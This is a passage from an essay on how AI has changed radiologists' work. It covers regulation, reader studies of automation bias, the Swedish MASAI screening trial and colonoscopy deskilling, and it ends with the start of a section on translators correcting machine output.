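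Some hospitals that use AI heavily have also hired many radiologists. The Mayo Clinic had about 260 radiologists in 2016 and more than 400 in 2025, when it was using over 250 AI models, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. This growth is far above the national rate, so the clinic isn't typical.

Hinton's warning influenced some careers. The resident in The New Republic knows a few people who chose other fields because of such predictions. But The Penn Gazette's *Premature Autopsy* reports that the number of American medical students choosing diagnostic radiology nearly doubled between 2020 and 2024.

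### Why hospitals still need radiologists

These figures show that Hinton's advice was bad, but they are weak evidence about whether machines can read scans, because American hospitals need a physician's signature however good the machine is. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final read. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, also sets much stricter requirements for software that works without a physician. As Works in Progress explains, the maker of an assistive tool has to show that it matches tools already on the market. An autonomous tool must also reject any scan it can't read reliably, such as one that is blurry or comes from an unusual scanner.

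Liability adds to the pressure to keep a person involved. Diagnostic errors account for roughly a third of American malpractice payouts, and one faulty program could harm many patients at once. Some insurers therefore refuse to cover diagnoses that no physician has reviewed. Radiologists who remain liable will keep checking everything, which uses up much of the time the software was meant to save. In Euronews' *Will AI replace radiologists or make them more efficient?* (2024), the radiologist Saurabh Jha likens the result to driving with a passenger who points out everything on the road.

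Until recently, though, the tools were too narrow to replace radiologists even if the rules had allowed it. A typical model answers one question about one type of image, such as whether a chest CT scan shows lung nodules. About 60% of models are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, but these models cover a minority of actual scans. A tool's accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points at a new hospital. Of the 2024 models whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one.

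Hinton's own main explanation is that demand is elastic, so when AI makes reading cheaper, doctors order more scans. This could raise the total hours of reading only under demanding conditions. Suppose reading makes up a share *s* of the cost of a scan, and each 1% fall in cost raises the number of scans by ε%. If AI cuts reading time per scan by a small percentage *x*, total reading hours *H* change by about

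$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx (\varepsilon s - 1)\,x$$

If reading made up a quarter of the cost of imaging, the price elasticity of demand, ε, would have to exceed 4 for radiologists to end up with more reading, and demand is rarely that sensitive to price. But demand also depends on waiting time. When hospitals replaced film with digital images, the typical wait for an emergency patient's X-ray report fell from 76 hours to 38, and the use of imaging per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

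AI has not yet brought a comparable gain in speed. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist and past president of the Radiological Society of North America, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down, because someone has to sort the true findings from the false ones. Ageing patients and wider insurance coverage therefore better explain most of the extra scans so far.

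The last explanation is that radiologists do much more than read images. Works in Progress cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which they spent only 36% of their time on image interpretation. The study predates Hinton's prediction, so it can't have been a response to it. But a reader pointed out in a comment under the essay that the total includes meals, teaching and interventional radiology, in which doctors use imaging to guide procedures inside the body. Many radiologists do little teaching or interventional work, and reading probably takes up most of their working day.

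### From using AI to governing it

Langlotz gave the profession its best-known reply, that AI won't replace radiologists, but radiologists who use AI will replace those who don't. He first said it within a year or two of Hinton's speech and repeated it to Knowable Magazine in 2026. He argues that people and machines make different mistakes. He imagines an AI that finds 95% of lung nodules and a radiologist who finds 90%. If their misses were unrelated, the two together would overlook only 0.5%. In practice they would do worse, because some nodules are hard for both to find and the radiologist has to recognise which of the machine's extra findings are real.

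The slogan has predicted what would happen to jobs no better than Hinton did. About half of American radiologists use AI in some form, according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, and the shortage of radiologists gives the other half little reason to fear for their jobs. In a 2025 survey that Works in Progress cites, only 19% of respondents who had begun to pilot or deploy AI in radiology reported a high degree of success. Such surveys measure how much people use AI and how well it works, but they are a poor guide to what people expect, because a radiologist can use AI every day and still think it will take over.

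Another reply is that the work centres on patients rather than images. Tonie Reincke, an interventional radiologist in Texas, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a computer "can't hold a patient's hand when they're crying." That fairly describes Reincke's own work. Hospitals also paid radiologists to perform procedures and advise other doctors long before deep learning, so this redefinition of skill isn't an invention. But many diagnostic radiologists rarely meet a patient, and for them bedside care is more a hope for the future than a description of their current work.

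More recently, radiologists have claimed responsibility for overseeing AI tools. In 2024 five radiology societies published a joint statement on how to monitor these tools in use and judge whether they are suitable for working autonomously, as RSNA reported. In 2026 the American College of Radiology approved its first guidance on how imaging facilities should handle AI and described the design of a registry that lets practices track how their tools perform (American College of Radiology's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026)).

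Someone has to monitor AI tools, given how much their accuracy varies between hospitals. Imaging Technology News' *Taming AI Sprawl in Radiology* (2026) describes a radiologist with three AI tools for one chest scan, each with its own definition of "urgent". Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, suggests monitoring radiologists too. If a tool is right 95% of the time and a radiologist accepts 99 of its 100 answers, at least four of the accepted answers are wrong, and Kottler would talk to that radiologist. This check can miss errors, because a radiologist who accepts exactly 95 answers may have accepted all five wrong ones and rejected five right ones.

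Doctors are also poorly prepared for this role. More than a quarter of physicians in a 2026 American Medical Association survey had received no training in AI, and only 11% had received a lot. The survey covered physicians in general, so radiologists may be better prepared.

### Dissent and pressure to replace radiologists

Joshua Ewell, in *The John Henry Generation* (2025), rejects most of this. His title refers to the railway worker of American legend who beat a steam drill and died of the effort. Ewell, a radiologist himself, writes that "We interpreters of medical imaging will be replaced". He attributes his colleagues' optimism to ego and to the thought that it won't happen in their lifetime. He expects AI to relieve the shortage at first, but he thinks the price of each reading will then fall, pay will fall with it, and good students will go elsewhere.

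Ewell has nothing obvious to gain from saying this, which makes him more credible than a company selling AI. But he directs a teleradiology service, where doctors read scans remotely, so he sees the part of the profession that is easiest to automate. His evidence is mostly the forecasts of AI researchers. Pay and recruitment have gone up so far, but that doesn't refute him, because he predicted relief before decline.

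Trainees disagree about how AI will affect their careers. The resident in The New Republic describes some who expect it to lighten their work and others who plan to take the best-paid job they can find and save money until the job market collapses. The resident expects something in between, but worries that if AI takes over the "easy" scans, new radiologists won't get the practice on thousands of ordinary cases that makes those scans easy to read.

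Even reassuring forecasts tend to have a time limit. Hu (2026), a Canadian radiology resident who has worked for ten years as an AI engineer, expects physicians to remain pivotal for the next 10 to 20 years. An American student who starts medical school now will need about ten years to qualify as a radiologist, which is as long as the short end of that forecast.

Hu was responding to Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals. In March 2026 Katz said his hospitals could save money by replacing "a great deal of radiologists" with AI if regulators allowed it (Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace*). Radiologists called the remarks "dangerous" and "naive". One would expect this quarrel from Abbott's theory of professions, since the threat to radiologists' jurisdiction comes from an employer who could buy the software.

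### Three departments with similar tools

In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied what radiologists do when an AI tool's output differs from their own opinion. Over ten months, beginning in 2019, they observed 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital for more than 500 hours and documented over 1,000 cases. Each of three departments used a different tool based on neural networks. All three tools had good published results, but none showed how its output was reached. The radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the tool's output. In each department, the two differed in most of the observed cases.

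The chest radiologists, who were looking for lung cancer, investigated their disagreements with the AI tool by zooming in on the spot it had marked, changing the contrast, scrolling through neighbouring slices and comparing older scans. In one case the tool marked three possible nodules that a radiologist had not reported. He examined each, accepted two and rejected the third. The department came to rely on this step. When the tool failed to load one afternoon, a radiologist contacted the technician twice, put the case aside, and then reluctantly finished it without the tool.

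The breast radiologists usually glanced at the marks and dismissed them, which one of them called blowing them off. They each assessed over 100 patients a day, at less than three minutes per case. Their impatience had a statistical basis as well. If a share *p* of the women have cancer, the chance that a woman whose scan the tool marks really has it is

$$\frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

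Sensitivity is the share of cancers the tool marks, and specificity is the share of healthy women it leaves unmarked. With invented values of 90% for both, and cancer in 6 of every 1,000 women, the tool marks about five women who have cancer and 99 who don't. A radiologist who dismisses every mark will be right 95% of the time but will get no benefit from the tool.

The third department estimated children's bone age from hand X-rays. Its radiologists compared each X-ray with a textbook that has one standard image per year of age, whereas the tool gave answers like "6 years 4 months". They could not work out where such precision came from. One radiologist judged a child to be 8 or 9, then saw that the tool had put the age close to 10. She checked the X-ray against the textbook again, found nothing new, and kept her answer.

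Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that the chest radiologists engaged with their tool because they saw it as complementing their abilities and because CT scans gave them plenty of material for checking its results. The breast radiologists had too little time, and the bone-age readers had only one flat image. Attitudes to AI were similar in all three departments, so general hostility to machines doesn't explain the difference.

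The researchers didn't have the patients' long-term outcomes, so the study can't show which department served its patients best. It covered one well-funded hospital, and the tools are now seven years old. The radiologists who ignored the AI weren't necessarily in denial, since the tools' published accuracy was roughly that of radiologists, and older mammography software had led to more biopsies in ordinary clinics without finding more cancers. Still, the fieldwork shows that "a radiologist reviews the AI's result" can mean either a careful investigation or a mouse click.

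### What AI can read, and what it may read alone

Knowable Magazine reports that AI now matches or exceeds radiologists on some well-defined tasks. It does best on common conditions with many labelled examples, such as pneumonia and certain tumours. In 2017, a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. AI tools do worse when disease is mild or unusual, or when one condition resembles another, and they may lack context that a person would use. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding.

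The argument that AI tools are too narrow to do a radiologist's job is becoming weaker. In September 2026 the FDA cleared one of the first chest X-ray tools built on a foundation model, a large network that developers can adapt to many tasks. The tool detects lung nodules, collapsed lungs and several other abnormalities (Hall, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, 2026). The FDA has also given two programs that draft whole reports "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review but isn't permission to sell. One is from Aidoc (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026) and the other is from Harrison.ai (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026).

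Europe has gone further in letting software report alone. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained clearance for an autonomous chest X-ray tool (The Verge Today, *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU*). In October 2025 the Berlin company Vara received a certificate for AI that acts as an independent second reader of mammograms, and in September 2026 it received another for AI that reports clearly normal mammograms by itself.

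| System | Permission | What people still read |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | US, 2018: diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs | Images the software rejects |
| Oxipit ChestLink | EU, 2022: some chest X-rays | The remaining X-rays |
| Vara, second reader | EU, 2025: one of the readings of a mammogram | The other reading |
| Vara, autonomous triage | EU, 2026: clearly normal screening mammograms | Every other mammogram, at least once |

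IDx-DR, an ophthalmology system, was the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. Vara's newest permission, which lets its AI clear mammograms alone, covers only organised screening of women without symptoms. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that the company's main study tested radiologists working with AI support, not the AI working alone. Screening programmes don't have to adopt the autonomous mode, and Vara does not expect any to switch immediately.

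Under this arrangement, nobody checks the individual mammograms that the AI clears. Instead, a monitoring system tracks each site's equipment, cancer detection rate and recall rate (the share of women called back for more tests), and returns the site to full human reading if these move outside set limits. A cancer in a cleared image would normally be found only when the woman developed symptoms or came back for her next screening. Vara, which sells the AI, also built the monitoring system, so radiologists who hope to specialise in governing AI will have to compete with the companies that sell it.

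### Accuracy and self-interest

Radiologists were right that Hinton had mistaken one task for the whole job, as he now admits, and that software often performed worse in ordinary hospitals than in tests. Their argument from the workforce figures is less convincing. Rising pay shows that hospitals need radiologists, but part of that need comes from payment rules that would apply even if the software were perfect.

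Safety arguments and self-interest are hardest to separate in the debate on autonomous reading. In a letter quoted in AuntMinnie's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*, the ACR and RSNA told the FDA that software should not yet work without physicians. They wanted assurance that it would be as safe and effective as the doctors it replaced, including at using context and noticing secondary findings. That was a reasonable objection to tools that each looked for one abnormality, but it also protected the societies' members, who would have had a motive to object anyway.

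Their standard is fair as long as it applies to people too. Knowable Magazine puts radiologists' average error rate at 3 to 5%, so a machine can meet the standard without being perfect. The demand to notice secondary findings makes sense for a chest CT, which may show disease in several organs, but is less relevant to a screening mammogram, where the reader mainly decides whether to call the woman back. If trials find that autonomous triage misses no more cancers than two radiologists do, people who still oppose it as unsafe will be in denial in the sense Kasparov's critics meant.

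## Radiologists as checkers of AI: what reading experiments show

In most hospitals, a radiologist still decides what to report after AI has analysed a scan. This protects patients from the AI's mistakes only if radiologists can tell when it is wrong. Several research teams have tested how well they do this, and the experiments are the most direct evidence on how experts oversee a machine that matches or outperforms most of them at a task.

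### Chest X-rays with and without AI

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists, mostly through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The radiologists assessed chest X-rays of 324 past patients at Stanford's hospital. They saw either the image alone or the image with the AI's probability for each finding, the patient's clinical history, or both. Every radiologist worked under all four conditions, so the researchers could compare each radiologist's assessments across them.

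The AI was CheXpert, an academic model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and given no patient histories. Many chest findings have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital to estimate the probability of each finding. A finding counted as present if their average estimate was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with a panel of experts, who could all make the same mistake.

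By that standard, the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of the AI's output and a radiologist's own opinion would have beaten 86% of them. Yet seeing the AI's output did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy. Their answers moved about 18% closer to the AI's, so they hadn't ignored it, and they took 4% longer per case. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their average error by 4%.

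On average, the gains and losses from AI cancelled out. Radiologists did better with AI when it was confident that a finding was absent, and worse when it gave a probability in the middle of the range. AI also helped radiologists who had been unsure without it, and hurt those who had already been confident that nothing was there. Extra information cannot make an ideal reasoner less accurate on average, so the radiologists must have been combining the AI's predictions badly with what they already knew.

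### How the radiologists combined the two opinions

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues looked at 68 radiologists who had assessed the same patients with and without AI. For 33 of them, at least two weeks passed between readings of the same X-ray, so that they would not remember it. The researchers described each radiologist's answer with the equation

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b\,L + d\,\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

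Here *q* is the probability the radiologist gave without AI and *p* the probability with it. *L*, the evidence in the AI's output, is the logarithm of the factor by which that output should multiply the odds. An ideal reasoner would have *b* = *d* = 1. The best estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight compared with their own opinion. Suppose a radiologist puts a finding at 20% and the AI's output should quadruple the odds. The correct probability is then 50%, but the estimated weights give only 30%.

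The radiologists also seem to have treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. In an invented example, 10% of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist notices a shadow and puts the probability at 50%, while the AI's estimate is 30%. The radiologist should probably become less confident, because the AI analysed the same shadow and gave a lower probability. A radiologist who overlooks this and compares the AI's 30% only with the usual 10% will take it as evidence of disease and, using the estimated weights, go up from 50% to about 59%.

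Nobody can observe this reasoning directly, so the researchers inferred it by comparing versions of the equation. The version in which radiologists ignored the overlap fitted their answers much better than versions in which they allowed for it. Underweighting the AI couldn't by itself explain the results, because a radiologist who did only that would move in the right direction, though not far enough, and would still benefit. In the experiment, radiologists instead raised their probabilities when the AI's figure was between 20% and 60%, where an ideal reasoner would on average have lowered them.

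Agarwal and colleagues did not preregister this modelling, which assumes that the probabilities a radiologist reported capture everything the two opinions had in common. The harm from middling AI predictions is more certain, because the experiment measured it directly.

### Giving each case to the radiologist or the AI

The researchers then worked out who should read each case. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, it did better alone than a radiologist who could see its output, and it took no human time. When its prediction was uncertain, radiologists did better without seeing it. The best policy therefore sorts cases by the AI's confidence and assigns few to a radiologist and AI together. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, radiologists would read 51% of cases if a missed diagnosis were extremely costly, mostly without AI. If a miss cost less than $100, the AI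 would decide nearly every case.

Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the study, had already argued in a 2025 editorial with the physician Eric Topol that radiologists and AI should have separate roles. "We're stuck between distrust and dependence," he said in an RSNA press release (2025).

The case for separating the work of radiologists and AI depends on the mistakes radiologists make when they combine the AI's information with their own. Without those mistakes, many more cases would go to radiologists working with AI. The participants had prepared with instructions, a video and fifty examples, and months of experience with one tool might teach them more. The calculation also treats one finding at a time, whereas a real X-ray may show several. Radiologists who know that the AI has kept the easy cases may also read the rest differently.

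### Why experience did not predict who benefited

A hospital might try to avoid these problems by giving AI only to the radiologists who use it well. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) looked for ways to identify these radiologists, using data from the same experiment on 140 radiologists and 15 kinds of finding. On a 100-point scale, AI raised the error of the most harmed radiologist by about 1.3 points and lowered that of the most helped by about 1.4 points.

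Years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not predict these differences, separately or together. When a model used all three to predict which radiologists would benefit more, those radiologists improved by 0.07 points and the others by 0.09.

Weaker radiologists also did not reliably gain more from AI, although people often assume that they do. A radiologist who has bad luck on a set of unaided cases will look weak, and will probably do better on the next attempt with or without AI. If researchers use the same cases to measure skill and improvement, they will credit the AI with the recovery. When Yu and colleagues deliberately did this, they found a strong relation between weakness and benefit. It disappeared when they measured skill on one set of cases and improvement on another.

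The AI's own accuracy mattered much more. When its probability was within 20 points of the experts' figure, radiologists improved by 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, they got worse by 17 points, though errors that large occurred in only 371 readings. Yu and colleagues suggest that radiologists could not consistently tell good predictions from bad ones.

That may also be why experience didn't help. Years of reading X-rays teach a radiologist what disease looks like, but not necessarily when a particular program is likely to be wrong. Similarly, a chess player's ordinary rating did not predict success in games with an engine. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the radiology data and found that people who judged their own accuracy better gained more from AI. This fits the explanation, because knowing when to accept another opinion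 requires knowing how good one's own is.

### Mammograms with deliberately wrong suggestions

Unlike the chest X-ray experiment, where the AI's mistakes were genuine, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used planted mistakes. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, and gave them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

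The table shows how often readers gave the correct rating. The last two columns convert these percentages into numbers of mammograms, assuming they apply to the second set, which had 28 correct and 12 wrong suggestions.

| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Wrong suggestions corrected (of 12) | Right suggestions spoiled (of 28) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
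| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 5.5 | 5.0 |

The two columns on the right measure oversight quality by comparing how many machine errors an overseer corrects with how many correct answers the overseer changes to wrong ones. Someone who accepted every AI suggestion would have rated 28 of the 40 mammograms correctly. Inexperienced readers rated about 25 correctly and very experienced readers between 28 and 29, so even the best group corrected barely more errors than it introduced.

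These numbers probably exaggerate the problem in ordinary practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a critical review, points out that the system was simulated and that the results cannot be applied directly to hospitals. A real product that was wrong 30% of the time might soon lose its users' trust. The comparison also doesn't show how the readers would have done without a suggestion, so part of the gap may come from correct suggestions helping them. And a "spoiled" rating may be off by only one step on the scale, with little effect on the patient.

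*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared readings with and without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, dangerous bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, the inexperienced readers found nothing suspicious in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The very experienced readers found nothing suspicious in 19 readings both with and without AI.

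Experience therefore seems to protect readers against false alarms, although it did not predict who benefited from AI in the chest X-ray data. These results may be compatible, because senior radiologists who reject the AI's wrong advice may also reject its correct advice, and the benefit depends on how they respond to both.

### Trusting AI too little and too much

Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists underused AI, while Dratsch and colleagues found that they made mistakes by following it. The same radiologist can do both, because someone who on average gives the AI only a quarter of the weight it deserves can still be badly misled when it is confidently wrong. For example, if a finding occurs in 10% of patients, a radiologist who correctly sees nothing unusual may estimate its probability at 10%. If the AI's estimate is 95%, the estimated weights imply that the radiologist's answer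 rises to about 35%, which may be enough to order an unnecessary test.

The right amount of trust in AI varies from case to case, and radiologists have trouble telling which case they are looking at, so they give too little weight to correct predictions and too much to wrong ones. Encouraging them to trust AI more would reduce the underuse but make false alarms more damaging.

How the AI's output is presented probably matters too. Dratsch's readers saw a finished rating that they could adopt, after ten correct ones in a row, whereas Agarwal's saw probabilities that they had to interpret. The contrast also depends partly on definitions. Agarwal and colleagues use "automation bias" only for people who give the machine more weight than their own information, and by that definition the average radiologist has the opposite problem. In the more usual sense, anyone who follows a suggestion against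 good evidence shows automation bias, even if they are sceptical the rest of the time.

AI can also change how sure a reader feels without changing the answer. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked radiology residents why they had revised their assessments after seeing AI output. When they changed a rating, they said about equally often that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked and that they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. Confidence gained this way does not help catch errors by the reader or the AI, as a second look at the image can.

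Experiments of this kind last hours or weeks, so they can't show what happens as people get used to a tool. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans as one hospital system introduced approved software for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some still overruled half of its positive findings, while others almost always accepted them.

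The fall in rejections could mean that radiologists had learned when the software was right, or that they were checking it less carefully. Agreement rates cannot distinguish between these explanations because they don't show who was correct. Over the study period, the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, while the speed of diagnosis stayed about the same. Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring, but most missed or falsely diagnosed clots would not show up in death rates.

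### The Swedish screening trial

A hospital can also use AI to decide how much human attention each scan gets. The MASAI trial tested this in Sweden's national breast screening programme, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to the standard procedure or to screening with AI.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how radiologists used AI to read mammograms. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth at each score. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas. The marks stayed hidden until the radiologist chose to display them, and radiologists were instructed to do so at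 the end of the reading. For the riskiest 1% of mammograms, they were instructed to call the woman back unless the AI's finding was obviously false.

| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
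| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group than in the standard group, with 44% fewer readings and no more false alarms. The reduction in readings follows almost directly from the design. If one mammogram in ten gets two readings and the rest get one, a hundred women need 110 readings instead of 200.

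Detecting more cancers isn't always better, because some would never have harmed the woman. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next screening, or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Lund University's announcement, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, describes this as 12% fewer interval cancers, but a difference of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.41). The trial did show, by the criterion set in advance, that AI-supported screening was not more than 20% worse on this measure.

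Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared later. The next screening might have caught many of the other extra cancers anyway, though finding them sooner may help. Some may be harmless. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive type of early cancer, so harmless cancers are less likely to explain most of the difference. The higher share of cancers found at screening doesn't show whether the extra cancers were harmful, because finding harmless ones raises that share too.

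### Why the division of labour may matter more than attitude

The same 16 radiologists read for both groups. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms they would read, so the AI group did not get more capable or more enthusiastic readers. They found more cancers in the AI group, with far fewer readings.

Under this arrangement, a radiologist could misjudge an individual AI score without doing much harm. A person still looked at every mammogram, and a second person looked at those most likely to show cancer. Hiding the marks let readers form their own opinion first. The rule for the riskiest 1% left less room for the underweighting that Agarwal and colleagues observed.

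This explanation is still an inference, since the trial changed several things at once. Radiologists in the AI group saw risk scores and marks, and they also worked in a different order of single and double reading. Nobody has separated these effects. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that the research team is now running the AI on the control group's mammograms to see how it influenced the radiologists. The results come from one AI product and one make of mammography machine, with mostly experienced readers. Charities and public bodies paid for the trial, not the AI's manufacturer.

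Two other prospective studies had mixed results. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a review of the field, describes ScreenTrustCAD, in which one radiologist with AI found at least as many cancers as two radiologists. AI alone did about as well as the two radiologists. In South Korea's AI-STREAM study, a single radiologist read each mammogram and found 13.8% more cancers with AI support. This result counts against a general claim that AI does not help radiologists who can see its output. The review advises against averaging these results with MASAI's because the studies were designed to answer different questions.

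A bolder arrangement would let radiologists skip the mammograms that AI rates as low-risk. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 past examinations, which estimated that this could cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. A study of past examinations can't show how radiologists would behave if nearly all the mammograms they read were ones that AI had flagged as suspicious.

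### Showing uncertainty and drafting reports

If radiologists can't tell when to trust AI, developers could have the software indicate when it is unreliable. At a radiology conference that ended on 3 December 2026, Manisha Bahl and colleagues presented a mammography system that sorts its predictions into reliable positives, reliable negatives and uncertain ones. When a prediction is uncertain, the system advises radiologists to rely on their own judgement. Agarwal and colleagues recommend something similar, but they would hide the uncertain predictions.

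Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports that readers found about 95% of cancers with this system, compared with 73.3% with ordinary AI and 61.7% with no AI. However, about a third of the women whom unassisted readers cleared had cancer, so the test set must have contained far more cancers than a screening programme would. Readers' overall ability to separate cancers from healthy breasts did not differ significantly, so they may have caught more cancers partly by becoming readier to call an image suspicious. Bahl says the system needs larger studies with more varied patients.

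There is less evidence on software that drafts a whole report for the radiologist to correct. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, assured language could make automation bias worse, because it may convey more confidence than the AI's analysis justifies. The review found no study that tested this directly. Checking a draft also differs from checking a probability or a mark on an image, because the radiologist has to notice findings the text leaves out as well as judge those it mentions. The results from MASAI and the chest X-ray experiment therefore can't show how safe drafting would be.

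### Unaided detection after working with AI

Checking a machine also requires skills that doctors may lose by relying on it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible growths on the doctor's screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who regularly used AI performed when it was switched off.

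The study took place at four Polish centres between September 2021 and March 2022, according to Reiss's *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. Researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the centres began using AI routinely in late 2021. The share in which the doctor found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to HMP Global Learning Network. That is a fall of six percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth.

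Doctors' odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in people aged 60 or over as in younger people, so even a modest change in who came for the procedure could have lowered the detection rate without any loss of skill. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for differences that nobody recorded. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warns that other factors might have influenced the findings. And a few months of data can't show whether a loss of skill would be permanent or would disappear after some practice without AI.

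Other research has not clearly supported the finding. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's results a "reassuring signal". Doctors may learn from one way of using AI and lose skill through another, or the Polish drop may have had a different cause. A stronger test would randomly assign some doctors to use AI for a long period, then compare how all the doctors perform without it.

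The Polish result may not apply to radiologists, because searching a moving camera image differs from reading a still X-ray. It also measures how well doctors find growths by themselves, not how well they catch the AI's errors. A doctor who has become less thorough could still recognise a false alarm after looking at the highlighted spot. Being less thorough would matter most for growths that the AI misses, because nothing on the screen prompts the doctor to look.

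## Translators: from translating to correcting machine output

Translators often do post-editing, in which they correct a machine's draft instead of translating from scratch. Their first idea of how a sentence might sound in the new language therefore comes from the machine. By contrast, radiologists who work with AI still look at the scan, and in some departments they form an opinion before seeing the software's findings.

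People were already correcting machine translations by 1966, when the ALPAC report judged the quality of both raw and post-edited output insufficient. American funding for machine translation then largely ended (Chechelnitsky, Gururaja and colleagues, *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI*, 2026). The statistical programs that later made translation software popular pieced sentences together from phrases that earlier translators had treated as equivalent, and the result was often clumsy enough to make readers wary. Neural systems, which spread from 2016, produce much smoother text. Since late 2022, translators and their clients have also used large language models such as ChatGPT, which can follow instructions about tone and terminology. Mistakes have become rarer, but they now tend to occur in sentences that read well.

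### The dispute over human parity

In March 2018, researchers at Microsoft announced that their neural system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. They meant that when bilingual judges scored translations one sentence at a time, the scores for the machine's translations and for professional ones did not differ significantly.

Two groups re-tested the claim the same year. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk asked professional translators to choose between the human and machine versions. The translators had no significant preference on accuracy when they saw isolated sentences, but they preferred the human version when they saw whole documents. A machine can translate each sentence acceptably and still give a company one name in the first paragraph and another in the third, which a judge who sees only single sentences can't notice.

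Antonio Toral and colleagues found that about half of the Chinese test text had been translated from English, and translated text tends to be simpler and easier to translate back. On the sentences originally written by Chinese journalists, the human translations were judged better than the machine's. Professional translators also saw a wider gap between human and machine than non-experts did.

Translators had good reason to reject Microsoft's claim, because the judges had missed differences that professionals could see. A result of "no significant difference" may mean only that the test was not sensitive enough to find one. But the objections applied to one system and one test, and both have long been out of date.

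### What the annual evaluations find

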